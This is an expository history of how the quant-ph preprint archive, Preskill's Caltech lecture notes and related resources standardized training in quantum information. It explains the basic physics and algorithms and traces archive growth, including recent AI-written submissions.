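# How Textbooks, Lecture Notes and Summer Schools Standardized Training in Quantum Information

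## Quantum information in the mid-1990s and what a newcomer had to learn

Quantum information is the study of storing, sending and processing information in systems that obey quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms, electrons and photons. It includes quantum computing, which uses such systems to calculate. The subject grew out of physics, computer science, mathematics and engineering, mostly between 1980 and 2000. The physicist Caves (2013), in *Quantum Information Science*, calls it nascent in the 1980s, firmly founded in the 1990s and "definitely a field by 2000". In 2000 no laboratory controlled more than a handful of quantum bits, so the field had a shared body of theory, and people trained in it, well before it had a useful machine. Much of the training relied on an online archive of preprints (papers that authors post before journal review), a set of lecture notes from the California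 Institute of Technology (Caltech), one large textbook, and a circuit of schools and workshops.

### The basic ideas

An ordinary bit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two such states as well, such as two energy levels of an atom or two polarizations of a photon. But a qubit can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. Physicists write this as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the weights a and b, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex numbers and satisfy |a|² + |b|² = 1.

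Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and leaves the qubit in the matching state. So nobody can learn the amplitudes a and b from a single qubit. Preskill (2021) illustrates this limit with a game in *Quantum computing 40 years later*. Alice sends Bob either the state 0 or an equal superposition of 0 and 1, with even odds, and Bob has to say which. His best possible measurement succeeds about 85% of the time. A related result, the no-cloning theorem, rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state.

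Two qubits are entangled when their joint state does not split into a separate state for each. In the simplest case, each qubit on its own gives a random 0 or 1, yet the two results always match. Across several different choices of measurement, entangled systems show correlations stronger than any values fixed in advance could produce. Everyday objects can match, as a pair of gloves posted to two cities does, but they never show these stronger correlations. Entanglement also makes quantum systems very hard to describe, because a general state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, while qubits that are not entangled need only two real numbers each. For 300 qubits, 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, although measuring those qubits yields only 300 ordinary bits.

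A quantum gate is an elementary operation on one or two qubits. The Hadamard gate, for instance, turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit at that point gives either result with equal probability. Applying the gate a second time instead returns the qubit to 0 with certainty, because the two contributions to the amplitude for 1 have opposite signs and cancel. Quantum algorithms arrange such cancellations on a large scale, so that wrong answers mostly cancel and right ones add up. The book chapter *The Birth of Quantum Computing* (2021) corrects the common mistake of thinking that a quantum computer solves hard problems by trying every solution at once.

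Quantum error correction protects the state of one qubit by spreading it over several. With ordinary bits, one can keep three copies and take a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because the no-cloning theorem forbids the copies and measurement destroys the state. Instead, one encodes a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ as a|000⟩ + b|111⟩, a single entangled state rather than three copies. One can then test whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third do, without learning the value of any of them. If one qubit has flipped, the two results identify it, and a gate flips it back.

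Qubits also suffer errors that change the sign between the 0 part and the 1 part, and the three-qubit code makes those three times as likely. The mathematician Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, recalls noticing that the Hadamard gate turns sign errors into flips and vice versa. A second three-qubit code, built with that gate, therefore corrects sign errors. He encoded each qubit of one code in the other to get a nine-qubit code that corrects any error on any single qubit.

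### How the field came together

Caves begins his short history with the foundations of quantum mechanics, an obscure specialty in the 1960s and 1970s. Its practitioners studied Bell inequalities, which limit the correlations that values fixed in advance can produce, and experiments in the early 1980s found correlations above that limit. Some physicists then hoped to use entanglement to signal faster than light, and the work that refuted this idea established the no-cloning theorem. Also during the 1960s and 1970s, a separate group of quantum opticians, electrical engineers and mathematical physicists worked out what one can measure and how well, partly because communications engineers needed to know how well their channels performed. By the early 1980s this group had a general description of every way a quantum state can change, including through noise.

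Applications followed in the 1980s. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard devised quantum key distribution, a way to share secret keys in which an eavesdropper unavoidably leaves traces. Richard Feynman argued in 1981 that a computer made of quantum parts might simulate quantum systems that are too hard for ordinary computers to simulate, and in 1985 David Deutsch gave a formal model of such a machine.

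Caves, a physicist, goes almost directly from Deutsch to the factoring algorithm of 1994, leaving out the computer scientists who supplied the steps in between. Preskill recounts that Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found a contrived problem in 1993 on which a quantum computer would far outpace a classical one, and that Daniel Simon soon found a cleaner example with an exponential advantage. Simon submitted his paper to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, but the programme committee rejected it over the objection of one member, Peter Shor of Bell Labs. Simon's algorithm found the hidden period of a function. Shor knew that the discrete logarithm problem, on which some cryptography depends, also involves a period, and in April 1994 he found a quantum algorithm for it. He had one for factoring within the week.

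Factoring also reduces to finding a period. To factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, and the numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a number several hundred digits long, no known classical method finds the period in reasonable time. A quantum computer could hold the remainders in superposition and use interference to find the period. The widely used RSA cryptosystem depends on factoring being hard, so people outside the specialty had a reason to pay attention.

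News of Shor's factoring algorithm first spread by rumour. Shor spoke on discrete logarithms at a Tuesday seminar. That weekend Vazirani telephoned to say he had heard that Shor could factor, and by then Shor had worked out how. Vazirani presented the algorithm at a meeting in Santa Fe in May. Artur Ekert and Richard Jozsa wrote a paper explaining it to physicists, many of whom first heard of it from Ekert's talk at an atomic physics conference in August. Shor mailed out drafts before he had finished the paper, and was still answering questions about their mistakes long after he had fixed them. Alexei Kitaev, in Russia, heard of the result but could not get a copy of the paper, so he worked out a different proof. His proof introduced the phase estimation algorithm, which became one of the field's standard tools.

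Shor conceded in the full version of his factoring paper, *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, that "nobody knows how to build a quantum computer". Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller had by then proposed a realistic design in which each qubit is a single trapped ion controlled by lasers, which drew in experimenters who already had such ions in their laboratories. The physicist Rolf Landauer's objection was harder to answer. Without error correction, a computation of a billion steps needs each step accurate to one part in a billion, which experimenters regarded as hopeless. Shor's nine-qubit code of 1995, and the codes that Andrew Steane found independently, answered the objection in principle. By the end of 1996, two and a half years after the factoring algorithm, theorists had shown that a quantum computer can run indefinitely if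 its errors are rare enough and not too strongly correlated.

### What each discipline lacked

Newcomers now had several literatures to read. The steering committee of a National Science Foundation workshop, which drew about 100 scientists and engineers in October 1999, wrote in its report, *Quantum Information Science*, that the early investigators had needed to master many aspects of physics, computer science, engineering and mathematics. Students who wanted to follow them could not tell which department to enter. The committee also described new interdisciplinary courses as enormously over-subscribed, though it was asking for money at the time and had reason to stress demand.

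A physicist typically lacked complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Preskill (2022), in *The Physics of Quantum Information*, sets out the minimum. A computer can solve problems in the class P in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the input's length; for problems in NP, it can at least check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe that factoring is in NP but outside P, and that it is not among the hardest problems in NP. A physicist needed these distinctions to explain what Shor had achieved and why it did not mean that quantum computers would solve every hard problem. Physicists also typically lacked information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s and which describes how far one can compress a message and how much one can send reliably through a noisy channel, and the error-correcting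 codes that came out of it.

Physicists also had gaps in their knowledge of quantum mechanics. Caves notes that the general theory of measurement went well beyond what courses taught, and often still teach. The computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *Quantum*, recalls that experts in quantum field theory asked him to explain the Bell inequality or Grover's algorithm, a basic quantum method for searching a list.

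Computer scientists had to learn quantum mechanics, but physics department courses were badly suited to them. These courses usually begin with a particle moving through space, which requires differential equations, while qubits require only vectors and matrices. Buzzell, Barthelemy and Atherton (2024), in *Quantum mechanics curriculum in the US*, analysed syllabi from research universities and found that 73.7% of instructors still began with the particle in space. *Characterization of Upper-Level Undergraduate Quantum Mechanics Courses in the U.S* (2025) reports a similar split, with 41 courses starting this way and 13 starting with two-state systems. Neither study covers the 1990s, but both treat starting with the particle as the traditional approach, so the share in 1995 was probably no lower.

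Computer scientists needed very little quantum mechanics, according to the physicist Mermin in *From Cbits to Qbits*, and he covered it in the first four or five lectures of his course. When he mentioned this to the director of a physics institute, the director replied that nothing taught after so short an introduction could have serious intellectual content. Mermin answered that an abstract quantum computer is about the simplest quantum system there is, a finite collection of two-state parts. He also argued that the hard part of quantum mechanics is learning to match the formalism to real phenomena, which someone who studies only algorithms never has to do. He added that building a quantum computer does take years of experience.

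Fortnow's *One Complexity Theorist's View of Quantum Computing*, which grew out of a talk in January 1999, likewise presented the subject as matrix multiplication with no physics. Fortnow thought physicists' notation was scaring off people who could have contributed. Fenner, in *A Physics-Free Introduction to the Quantum Computation Model*, made much the same complaint about expositions that rely on physical concepts. All three were promoting a short route and may have made it sound easier than it was. Still, computer scientists with no physics made important contributions, which suggests that the subject did not require years of study. The bigger problem was that a beginner had no way of knowing which few lectures' worth of quantum mechanics to learn.

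Mathematicians and engineers already knew some of what they needed. In *Quantum Information Processing, Science of*, an encyclopaedia entry for mathematicians, Knill and Nielsen could connect the new field to coding theory, operator algebras and topology, but had to explain from scratch what a qubit is and what measurement does to it. Electrical engineers usually knew about noise and channels, but were less likely to have met entanglement or complexity classes. Shor had taken more physics than most mathematicians, yet he also ran into difficulty. After hearing Bennett lecture on quantum key distribution in the late 1980s, he tried to prove it secure, but gave up because he could not see how to turn quantum mechanics into mathematics that would support a proof. In 2000 he and Preskill found a simple proof using quantum error-correcting codes, which had not existed when he first tried.

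### Canon and entry path

Fortnow described the wall between disciplines as the notation and definitions that each discipline assumes every first-year graduate student knows. An established field has a canon, which is the set of results, methods, notation and exercises that members expect one another to know. It also has an entry path, the ordered steps by which an outsider learns to read the research and then to do it.

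In 1994 quantum information had hardly any textbooks or courses, and people entered the field through luck and location. Shor heard Bennett and Vazirani because both came to speak at Bell Labs, and he saw Simon's paper because he sat on the committee that rejected it. He had never studied error-correcting codes at university but had learned about them from the mathematicians around him. Later, while studying a five-qubit code that other groups had found by computer, he asked his colleague Neil Sloane how to compute its symmetry group. The group had 5,160,960 elements, the same number as a group Sloane was studying for other reasons, and the two turned out to be the same. That coincidence led them to a general theory of quantum codes, which Daniel Gottesman reached independently. This was a wonderful way to learn the subject, but a university could not reproduce it for a whole class.

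Standardized training has to supply access to results, an order of study, a common notation, exercises, and contact with researchers. Readers could find results on quant-ph, the quantum physics section of the arXiv preprint server, whose listings begin in December 1994. John Preskill, a particle theorist who had changed fields, set out an order of study in his Caltech lecture notes. Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang's 2000 textbook, *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, gave readers from every discipline a common notation. The textbook and the Caltech problem sets also provided exercises. Students met researchers at summer schools and recurring workshops, such as the one at the Villa Gualino in Turin, which began with a handful of people and grew each year until the villa could no longer hold it.

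## The quant-ph preprint archive as a shared literature

In 1994, whether newcomers could get hold of a paper depended on whom they knew. Shor's factoring paper was circulating by email, but Kitaev, then at the Landau Institute, was outside the group that had it, as Preskill recalls in an oral history interview, Zierler's *John Preskill* (2021). Kitaev worked out his own version, helped greatly by knowing on good authority that such an algorithm existed. His version was more general than Shor's because it finds a whole class of hidden symmetries, including the period that Shor's algorithm looks for. Preskill calls this "the legend" about Kitaev's paper, and he was telling it second hand 27 years later, so the outline is more reliable than the details.

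Anyone with access to a good library could read the journals, but they were slow to publish. In 1993, Benjamin Schumacher submitted the paper that introduced the word "qubit", and *Physical Review A* published it in April 1995. A paper he wrote later with Richard Jozsa came out first, according to *20 years of qubits*, a post on the Caltech blog Quantum Frontiers.

In August 1991 Paul Ginsparg, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, started an automated server for the preprints that particle physicists had been emailing to one another. The server became arXiv, which added quant-ph eight months after Shor found his algorithm. Shor posted the full version of his paper there in August 1995, and Kitaev posted his own paper in November.

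Kitaev's paper later helped to bring him to California. Preskill had a defence research grant that could pay for a long-term visitor, and he asked colleagues whom to invite. Jozsa, whom Preskill trusted, had met Kitaev at a conference in Japan and recommended him. That recommendation led Preskill to read Kitaev's paper on the archive, and the paper impressed him so much that he arranged for Kitaev to visit Caltech in 1997. The two taught a course together the following year.

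### How a paper went through the archive

*Qutrit Entanglement*, by Caves and Gerard Milburn, is a good example from the period. It is about three-level counterparts of the qubit and is listed first in the archive's *Authors and titles for Oct 1999*. Caves and Milburn submitted the paper as a source file in TeX, the typesetting language used by physicists and mathematicians, and the server could produce printable pages from it. They noted in a comment line that they had sent the paper to *Optics Communications* on 1 September, so anyone with an internet connection could read it about a month after the journal's editors received it.

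Authors had to file each paper in one section. Until April 2007, a paper's permanent identifier consisted of the section's name, the year, the month and a running number, so Caves and Milburn's paper was number 1 in quant-ph for October 1999. arXiv then removed the section name from the identifier, and *About the Physics Archive* notes that this let arXiv rename sections and reclassify papers more freely. The choice of section mattered to authors because researchers subscribed by section. A paper on a superconducting circuit that behaves as a qubit, for instance, could go to quantum physics or condensed matter, which had different readers.

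Cross-listing eased this problem by letting an author file a paper in one section and have it appear in a second as well. *Authors and titles for December 1994*, the first quant-ph list, has 21 entries. Authors filed 12 of these papers in quant-ph itself, four in general relativity, four in high energy theory and one in condensed matter. None came from computer science, for which arXiv had no general section until 1998, so computer scientists who wanted to use the archive had to use a physics section.

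Every weekday the archive emailed subscribers the titles and abstracts that had arrived since the previous day's cutoff, and posted the same list on the web. In 2001, when seven or eight new papers appeared per working day, a researcher could read every abstract each morning, and so could a graduate student at a university where nobody else worked on the subject. On 26 November 2025, *Quantum Physics* (2025) had 106 entries, of which 46 were new submissions and the rest were cross-lists or replacements.

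Authors could also replace a paper with a corrected or extended version under the same identifier. According to its comment, the second version of one paper in the July 2025 list completes a table and adds a new method of proof. Revision lets authors correct mistakes in public, which Shor could not do with the drafts he had mailed out. But it also complicates the historical record. One high energy theory paper on the first quant-ph list got a second version in 2004. A search for early uses of "qubit" now finds that paper under December 1994, although the word appears only in the second version.

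The archive's moderators check that a submission is a scientific paper and belongs in its section, but they do not referee it. Most authors still sent their work to journals, and the archive's entry could later include the journal reference. The entry for the second paper on the October 1999 list, a three-page note on a measure of entanglement, has a reference to *Physics Letters A*. Anyone who read either paper the day it appeared had to judge it without a referee's help.

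### Growth

In 2001 authors filed 1,910 papers in quant-ph and cross-listed another 358 to it, according to *Article statistics for 2001*. December 2001 had 218 entries (180 papers and 38 cross-lists), roughly ten times the 21 in December 1994. Between those two months, cross-lists fell from 43% of entries to 17%. Perhaps authors had come to regard quant-ph as the natural first choice for this kind of work, although 21 entries is a small base for comparison.

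In 2021 authors filed 7,298 new papers in quant-ph, nearly four times the 2001 figure and about 4% of all new arXiv papers. The monthly lists, which also include papers cross-listed from other categories, had 156 entries for October 1999, 582 for October 2012, 808 for October 2020, 1,304 for October 2024 and 1,606 for October 2025. October 2025 was unusually busy, compared with 1,317 entries in March, 1,435 in September and 1,301 in November of that year. The average for March, July, September, October and November 2025 gives a pace of about 17,000 entries a year.

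These figures overstate the growth of quantum information for two reasons. Quant-ph covers all of quantum physics, including work on foundations that has nothing to do with computing or communication. The counts also rise when more researchers start posting their papers, even if the amount of research stays the same. In high energy physics, where posting became nearly universal early on, the number of papers posted each year levelled off in the late 1990s.

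A third complication is that AI probably explains part of the recent surge in submissions, so the entries for 2025 are a poor measure of how many people the field has trained. The blog post *The rising tide pt1* (2026) compares monthly quant-ph submissions with an exponential curve fitted to data from 2008 to July 2024, and finds that submissions have since climbed well above it. It also reports that, in samples of abstracts, the share classed as entirely AI-generated by Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, rose over the same period. Such programs make mistakes, though, and an author may use AI to write the abstract of a paper that would have existed anyway.

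### Where papers about qubits went

In 2015 Ginsparg searched the archive for the word "qubit" and emailed the results to Quantum Frontiers. He found 669,394 uses in 29,587 papers, about 23 per paper. The first real use was in the sixteenth quant-ph paper of March 1995, which a group including Bennett, David DiVincenzo and Shor posted on the 23rd. They credited the word to Schumacher. A group including Deutsch and Jozsa used it without credit in the next paper. Preskill first used it in February 1996.

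Ginsparg also counted the papers by the section where their authors first filed them. The table combines his figures for subsections into larger groups.

| Section of first filing | Papers using "qubit" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum physics (quant-ph) | 22,096 | 74.7% |
| Condensed matter | 5,584 | 18.9% |
| Computer science | 401 | 1.4% |
| Mathematics and mathematical physics | 386 | 1.3% |
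| High energy theory | 228 | 0.8% |
| All others | 892 | 3.0% |

About three-quarters of the papers on qubits were thus filed under quant-ph. Someone who read only that list would have seen an even larger share, because Ginsparg's count leaves out papers cross-listed there from other sections. Most of the papers filed elsewhere were in condensed matter. The largest group there, 3,350 papers, was in the subsection on very small electronic structures, and another 880 were in superconductivity. Many of these were probably about the materials and devices from which people were trying to build qubits.

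It is harder to say whether quant-ph was a common home for several disciplines, because Ginsparg counted papers by section, not by their authors' departments or training. The low count of 401 computer science papers has two possible explanations. Computer scientists may have filed their quantum work in quant-ph, where physicists would see it, in which case the low number reflects how well the archive brought people together. Or they may have written few such papers, or published them at conferences without posting them, in which case quant-ph was mainly a physicists' literature with some outside contributors. Bennett and Shor co-wrote the March 1995 paper, which shows that people from outside academic physics used the section from early on, but not in what proportion. Settling the question would require data on authors' affiliations.

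A search for "qubit" also misses some relevant work, because Mermin insisted on the spelling "qbit" and older papers wrote "two-level system". Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, thought it had close to 100% of the word's usage, enough to study its spread as one would study an epidemic. But he noted that neither of Schumacher's first two papers with the word is on arXiv.

### Finding the papers worth reading

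The archive lists papers in order of arrival, so a beginner could not tell from the list which results were basic, which were wrong, or what to read first. The order also affects citations. Asif-ul Haque and Ginsparg found in 2009 that in high energy physics the first few papers on a day's list later received far more citations than those at the end. This may be partly because ambitious authors time their submissions to appear at the top. By 2022 about 6% of quant-ph submissions were arriving within five minutes after the daily cutoff.

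By the summer of 2001, quant-ph was receiving about 150 new papers a month, and researchers were complaining about the volume. That July, a new journal, *Quantum Information and Computation*, published its first issue, on entanglement. Hoi-Kwong Lo, one of its managing editors and chief scientist at the New York company MagiQ Technologies, told Physics Today in *Quantum Computing Journal* (2001) that it was getting difficult to keep track of the papers and "distinguish the good ones from the bad ones". Lo had a journal to promote, but he was also describing a real gap, since most papers in the field then appeared on the archive and in scattered physics, mathematics and computer science journals. He hoped that a journal for the whole field would bring its different communities together. The new journal came out every two months, so researchers who wanted the latest results still had to read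 the archive.

Later filters selected directly from the archive's papers. The journal Quantum, which dates its founding to April 2016, referees papers also posted on arXiv. In 2026 it announced its 2,026th article and argued that selection by the research community mattered more as publications multiplied (Quantum 2026). In ten years it had published about as many papers as quant-ph gained entries every six weeks in 2025. That is much less to read, but it leaves out good papers published in other journals.

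SciRate, a website used mostly by quantum information researchers, is quicker because readers can vote for a preprint as soon as it appears. *The rising tide pt1* includes a small test of what the votes measure, in which two AI-text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, checked 1,650 abstracts from April 2026. Both classed 373 abstracts as AI-written and 847 as human, and they disagreed about another 246. Papers with apparently AI-written abstracts got about as many votes as the rest. This does not prove that SciRate fails as a filter, because researchers vote for results that interest them, and a good result can have a machine-written abstract.

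AI has made the moderators' job harder too. According to Data & Society, a research institute, they used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and clumsy writing was a useful warning sign. Now a paper with no substance can be fluent and full of citations, so moderators have to read carefully to catch it. arXiv's rejection rate was low and stable for years but has climbed sharply since 2023. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that arXiv was limiting each submitter to two papers a month. The limit applies only to the person who submits, so telescoper expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting.

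Filters of this kind help people who already know the subject, but students also need a reading order. The most thorough attempt to organize the early literature did not provide one. Adán Cabello, a physicist in Seville, posted *Bibliographic guide to the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information*, a long list of references, on the archive in 2000 and kept revising it. In the introduction, Cabello (2019) explains that he made the list mostly for his own use and that it is biased towards his "preferences, tastes and phobias". He asked readers to email him corrections and suggestions for essential works he had missed.

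The guide sorts some of its references by subject in about 28 pages, and then lists them alphabetically in more than 400. Many entries have a short comment. One paper is an easy introduction to Bell's argument featuring Sherlock Holmes, and another is, in Cabello's opinion, extremely useful for understanding Niels Bohr's reply to Einstein. A specialist could use these comments to trace a line of research, such as the one from a 109-vector proof of the Bell–Kochen–Specker theorem, a result in the foundations of quantum mechanics, to an 18-vector proof. But the reader must already know what the theorem is and why a shorter proof would be welcome. The subject lists open with John von Neumann's 1932 argument against hidden variables, which few people needed to work on quantum computing. Quantum algorithms come on page 27, and textbooks on page 30, under "Miscellaneous".

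## Preskill's Caltech course and its lecture notes

From autumn 1997, beginners could use the lecture notes John Preskill was posting on his Caltech web page as a guide to what to learn first. Preskill had come to quantum information only three years earlier, and he taught the course partly to learn it.

### From particle physics to quantum computing

Preskill started graduate school in 1975, just too late to help build the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles. His generation hoped to use the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, to find physics beyond that theory. Congress cancelled the machine in 1993, after digging had begun and the government had spent a couple of billion dollars. Preskill told Zierler that the cancellation left him in a mood to think about different things.

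While waiting for the collider, Preskill had been working on black holes. Stephen Hawking had calculated that a black hole slowly evaporates, and that its radiation carries no trace of what fell in. Most particle physicists found this disturbing because they believed that quantum mechanics can scramble information but never destroy it. In 1990 Kip Thorne, a Caltech colleague who worked on gravity, encouraged Preskill to teach a ten-week class on Hawking's radiation, and preparing it left him more puzzled. He began reading about what quantum mechanics allows people to do with information, and came across the no-cloning theorem before he cared about quantum computers.

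Preskill had missed several chances to become interested in quantum computers. Charles Bennett told him about David Deutsch's 1985 paper (in the mid-1980s by one of Preskill's accounts, in the early 1990s by another). Preskill read it and decided that a quantum computer was just an ordinary computer that flips coins, described in fancy language. He and Richard Feynman overlapped at Caltech for more than four years and talked often, but never about quantum computing. Feynman taught a class there with Carver Mead and John Hopfield on the limits of computing machines. Preskill later looked at the notes and students' recollections, and found that Feynman had dwelt on whether computing has to use up energy and had not told the class about his own 1981 proposal for simulating quantum systems.

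Preskill changed his mind after Artur Ekert visited Caltech to speak on quantum cryptography, about a month after Peter Shor discovered the factoring algorithm. Ekert mentioned Shor's result in his talk. Preskill recalls in *Black hole physics and new states of quantum matter with John Preskill*, an episode of the podcast The New Quantum Era, that he heard about it from Ekert because he was not among the people exchanging Shor's paper by email. He was impressed that the line between problems people can solve and problems they never will depends on the world being quantum, though he admits that he may have embellished the memory of his amazement.

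Jeff Kimble, who ran a quantum optics laboratory at Caltech, was excited too. He and Preskill started joint group meetings called the Quantum Computing Club. There Preskill learned what experimenters could do with atoms and light. Meanwhile, his own work turned to protecting quantum computers from noise.

### The course

Preskill first used teaching to master a subject in the early 1980s, with an advanced class on quantum field theory. Photocopies of his handwritten notes circulated widely. In 1997 he taught quantum computing for the same reason. Shor's algorithm was then three years old and quantum error correction was two. Fault tolerance, the theory of computing reliably when the error-correcting steps themselves go wrong, was one year old. The literature was still small enough for one person to read most of it and organize it.

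This time Preskill had the notes typeset and posted them more or less as he gave the lectures. An advanced class might have a few tens of students, but by his estimate thousands of people read the notes online. He has given no download figures, though he says people still often tell him the notes were their introduction to the field.

Preskill writes in *Course Information for Physics 219/Computer Science 219 Quantum Computation*, the course's main web page, that it ran for two terms in 1997–98. When he spoke to The New Quantum Era, he remembered a one-year class and thought that Caltech might have been the only place offering one. He taught the course jointly with Alexei Kitaev in 1998–99, and it grew to three terms in 2000–01. Both have taught it many times since, and Preskill was still teaching it in spring 2026.

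Kitaev began to influence the material on the day he and Preskill met in 1997. He explained an idea for computing with anyons, particles confined to two dimensions whose joint state can change when one of them moves around another. The information is stored across the whole arrangement, so a disturbance in one place cannot damage it. Preskill had studied anyons while waiting for the collider and was now studying error correction, but he had never connected the two. He understood the proposal within 15 minutes, and in 2004 he added a 68-page chapter on the approach, which became known as topological quantum computation. Kitaev's lectures for the course also became part of a textbook, *Classical and Quantum Computation*, which he wrote with Alexander Shen and Mikhail Vyalyi. Preskill (2005) recommended the book on his class web page, *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation*, calling it excellent but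 more technical and less comprehensive than Nielsen and Chuang's.

### What the notes cover

The first six chapters, written in 1997–98, fill a single 321-page file. Preskill expected physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers in the class. He told them that an earlier course on quantum mechanics would help but might not be essential, and promised to review information theory, coding theory and complexity theory as each came up. They would need a little group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, for error correction.

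The table compares the early typed chapters with the ones that Preskill now lists.

| Chapter | Early pages | Current pages | Date of current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction and overview | 30 | 30 | Autumn 1997 |
| 2. States and ensembles | 40 | 52 | July 2015 |
| 3. Measurement and evolution | 62 | 66 | July 2015 |
| 4. Quantum entanglement | 28 | 70 | 2001, incomplete |
| 5. Classical and quantum circuits | first half of a 91-page chapter | 54 | July 2015 |
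| 6. Quantum algorithms | rest of the same chapter | 64 | November 2020 |
| 7. Quantum error correction | 92 | 86 | March 2026 |
| 8. Fault-tolerant quantum computation | none | never typeset | |
| 9. Topological quantum computation | none | 68 | June 2004 |
| 10. Quantum Shannon theory | 64, as Chapter 5 | 97 | June 2025 |
| Total | | 587 | |

In the first chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, Preskill warns students that he will take the perspective of a theoretical physicist, and asks them to tell him when he assumes something they don't know. He then explains why a physicist is teaching a course about information. His first example is a box with a partition and a single molecule, which stores a 0 on the left or a 1 on the right. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left wherever it started. This can be done by removing the partition and slowly pushing the molecule left with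 a piston, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information always requires such work. Bennett found in 1973 that a computer can avoid it by never erasing anything. The computer runs forward, prints the answer and then runs backward to clear its memory. Feynman's class had studied the same subject. Preskill covers it in three pages and gets to factoring on the fifth page.

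Preskill compares running times to show students how much faster a quantum computer could factor large numbers. In 1997 a network of hundreds of workstations needed about a month to factor a 130-digit number, and he estimated that it would have needed ten billion years for a 400-digit number. A quantum computer that also took a month to factor the 130-digit number would factor the 400-digit number in less than three years.

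To show where such an advantage comes from, he uses a problem of Deutsch's. A box takes 24 hours to compute a function f, which turns one bit into another. Somebody wants to know whether f(0) and f(1) are equal, but has only 24 hours. An ordinary computer has to run the box twice. A quantum box acts on two qubits, and flips the second one whenever f of the first is 1. Preskill prepares the second qubit as |0⟩ − |1⟩ (leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1). Flipping this state only multiplies it by −1, so the value of f turns up as a sign. If the first qubit starts as |0⟩ + |1⟩, one run of the box changes it to

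(−1)^f(0) |0⟩ + (−1)^f(1) |1⟩.

When f(0) and f(1) are equal, the two signs match and the qubit is still in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩, apart from an overall sign that has no physical effect. When they differ, it is in the state |0⟩ − |1⟩. A single measurement can tell these two states apart with certainty, so it takes 24 hours to learn whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. The measurement does not reveal either value. Preskill stresses this limit because a student who measured the output in the obvious way would learn one value of f at random and gain nothing over an ordinary computer.

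Preskill begins teaching error correction by listing four obstacles that make it look impossible. He then shows how the three-qubit code overcomes three of them and how Shor's nine-qubit code overcomes the last, sign errors.

One of the four is Landauer's objection that small inaccuracies would pile up, which he had raised with Preskill in person. Landauer liked to open a door and slam it shut to show how clearly an ordinary bit differs from a qubit, which can be anywhere in between. If one qubit of the code drifts slightly, |000⟩ becomes |000⟩ + ε|100⟩, with ε very small. Checking whether pairs of qubits agree turns this continuous error into a yes-or-no one. With probability 1 − |ε|², the check finds no error, and the measurement itself restores the qubits to their original state. With probability |ε|², it finds that the first qubit has flipped completely, and a gate flips it back.

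### How a physicist orders the subject

Preskill opens the second chapter by admitting that he has discussed quantum theory for several lectures without defining it. The early version, *Foundations I*, sets out four axioms covering states, measurable quantities, the effect of measurement, and change over time. He then introduces the qubit as the spin of an electron, and for about seven pages he uses the theory of rotations, including the odd fact that turning an electron through a full circle reverses the sign of its state. A physicist would find this familiar and reassuring, but a computer scientist who needed only vectors and matrices would have to work through it, or be confident enough to skip it, before reaching a second qubit.

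Preskill's approach becomes useful when he introduces a second qubit. He asks students to imagine one qubit in the room and another locked in a vault. The axioms describe the pair, but they fail for the qubit in the room if the two are entangled. To predict measurements on that qubit alone, one needs a density operator, a matrix that can describe part of a larger system. Preskill uses the density operator to analyze a scheme for sending messages faster than light, which he says bright students sometimes propose.

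In the scheme, Alice and Bob share many pairs of entangled spins, which always agree if both people measure along the same axis. Alice takes her spins to the Andromeda galaxy. Bob sends one of two messages by measuring all of his spins either vertically, which leaves each of Alice's pointing up or down, or horizontally, which leaves each of hers pointing left or right. If Alice could tell which he had done, she would have the message at once. But when she measures a left- or right-pointing spin vertically, she gets up half the time and down half the time, just as she would from a random mixture of ups and downs. The two mixtures have the same density operator, so she can't tell them apart by measuring along any other axis either.

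Preskill then asks in what sense Bob's two actions differ. He has Bob telephone Alice and read out his results without naming the axis, while Alice measures her own spins vertically. If Bob also measured vertically, all their results match, but if he measured horizontally, only about half do. Bob's choice therefore makes a difference, but Alice can detect it only through the call, which travels no faster than light. Preskill then presents the general theorem that Bob can produce any mixture with the same density operator by choosing what to measure on a distant entangled system. The proof takes half a page because he prepared the main step earlier in the chapter.

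The third chapter treats noise and imperfect measurement as what happens to a system when no one observes its surroundings. The fourth covers Bell inequalities and uses of entanglement such as teleportation, which transfers an unknown quantum state using an entangled pair and an ordinary message. The original notes then covered information theory, followed by computing.

The 2005–06 course still followed this order. After two introductory lectures, Preskill spent six on foundations, about five on entanglement and about eight on information theory. The course began on 28 September, and he reached Shor's algorithm on 3 February, in lecture 29 of 37. This order suits theoretical physicists, who expect a general account of states and dynamics before any applications. It also gives students a theory of noise before they reach error correction. But computer scientists had to wait four months for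 a full treatment of Shor's algorithm, which had probably drawn them to the course.

By early 2016, Preskill had moved information theory to Chapter 10, so that circuits and algorithms now come sooner, directly after entanglement. In 2021, the first of three terms covered all of this material (Preskill, 2021, *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation*).

### An unfinished text

Preskill could publish each chapter of his notes as he finished it, whereas a printed textbook has to be complete on publication. He has left some chapters unfinished for decades, including the one on entanglement, which he last revised in 2001 and still marks as incomplete. Of the notes' 587 pages, 183 carry dates from 2025 or 2026, and 168 have not changed since 2004 or earlier.

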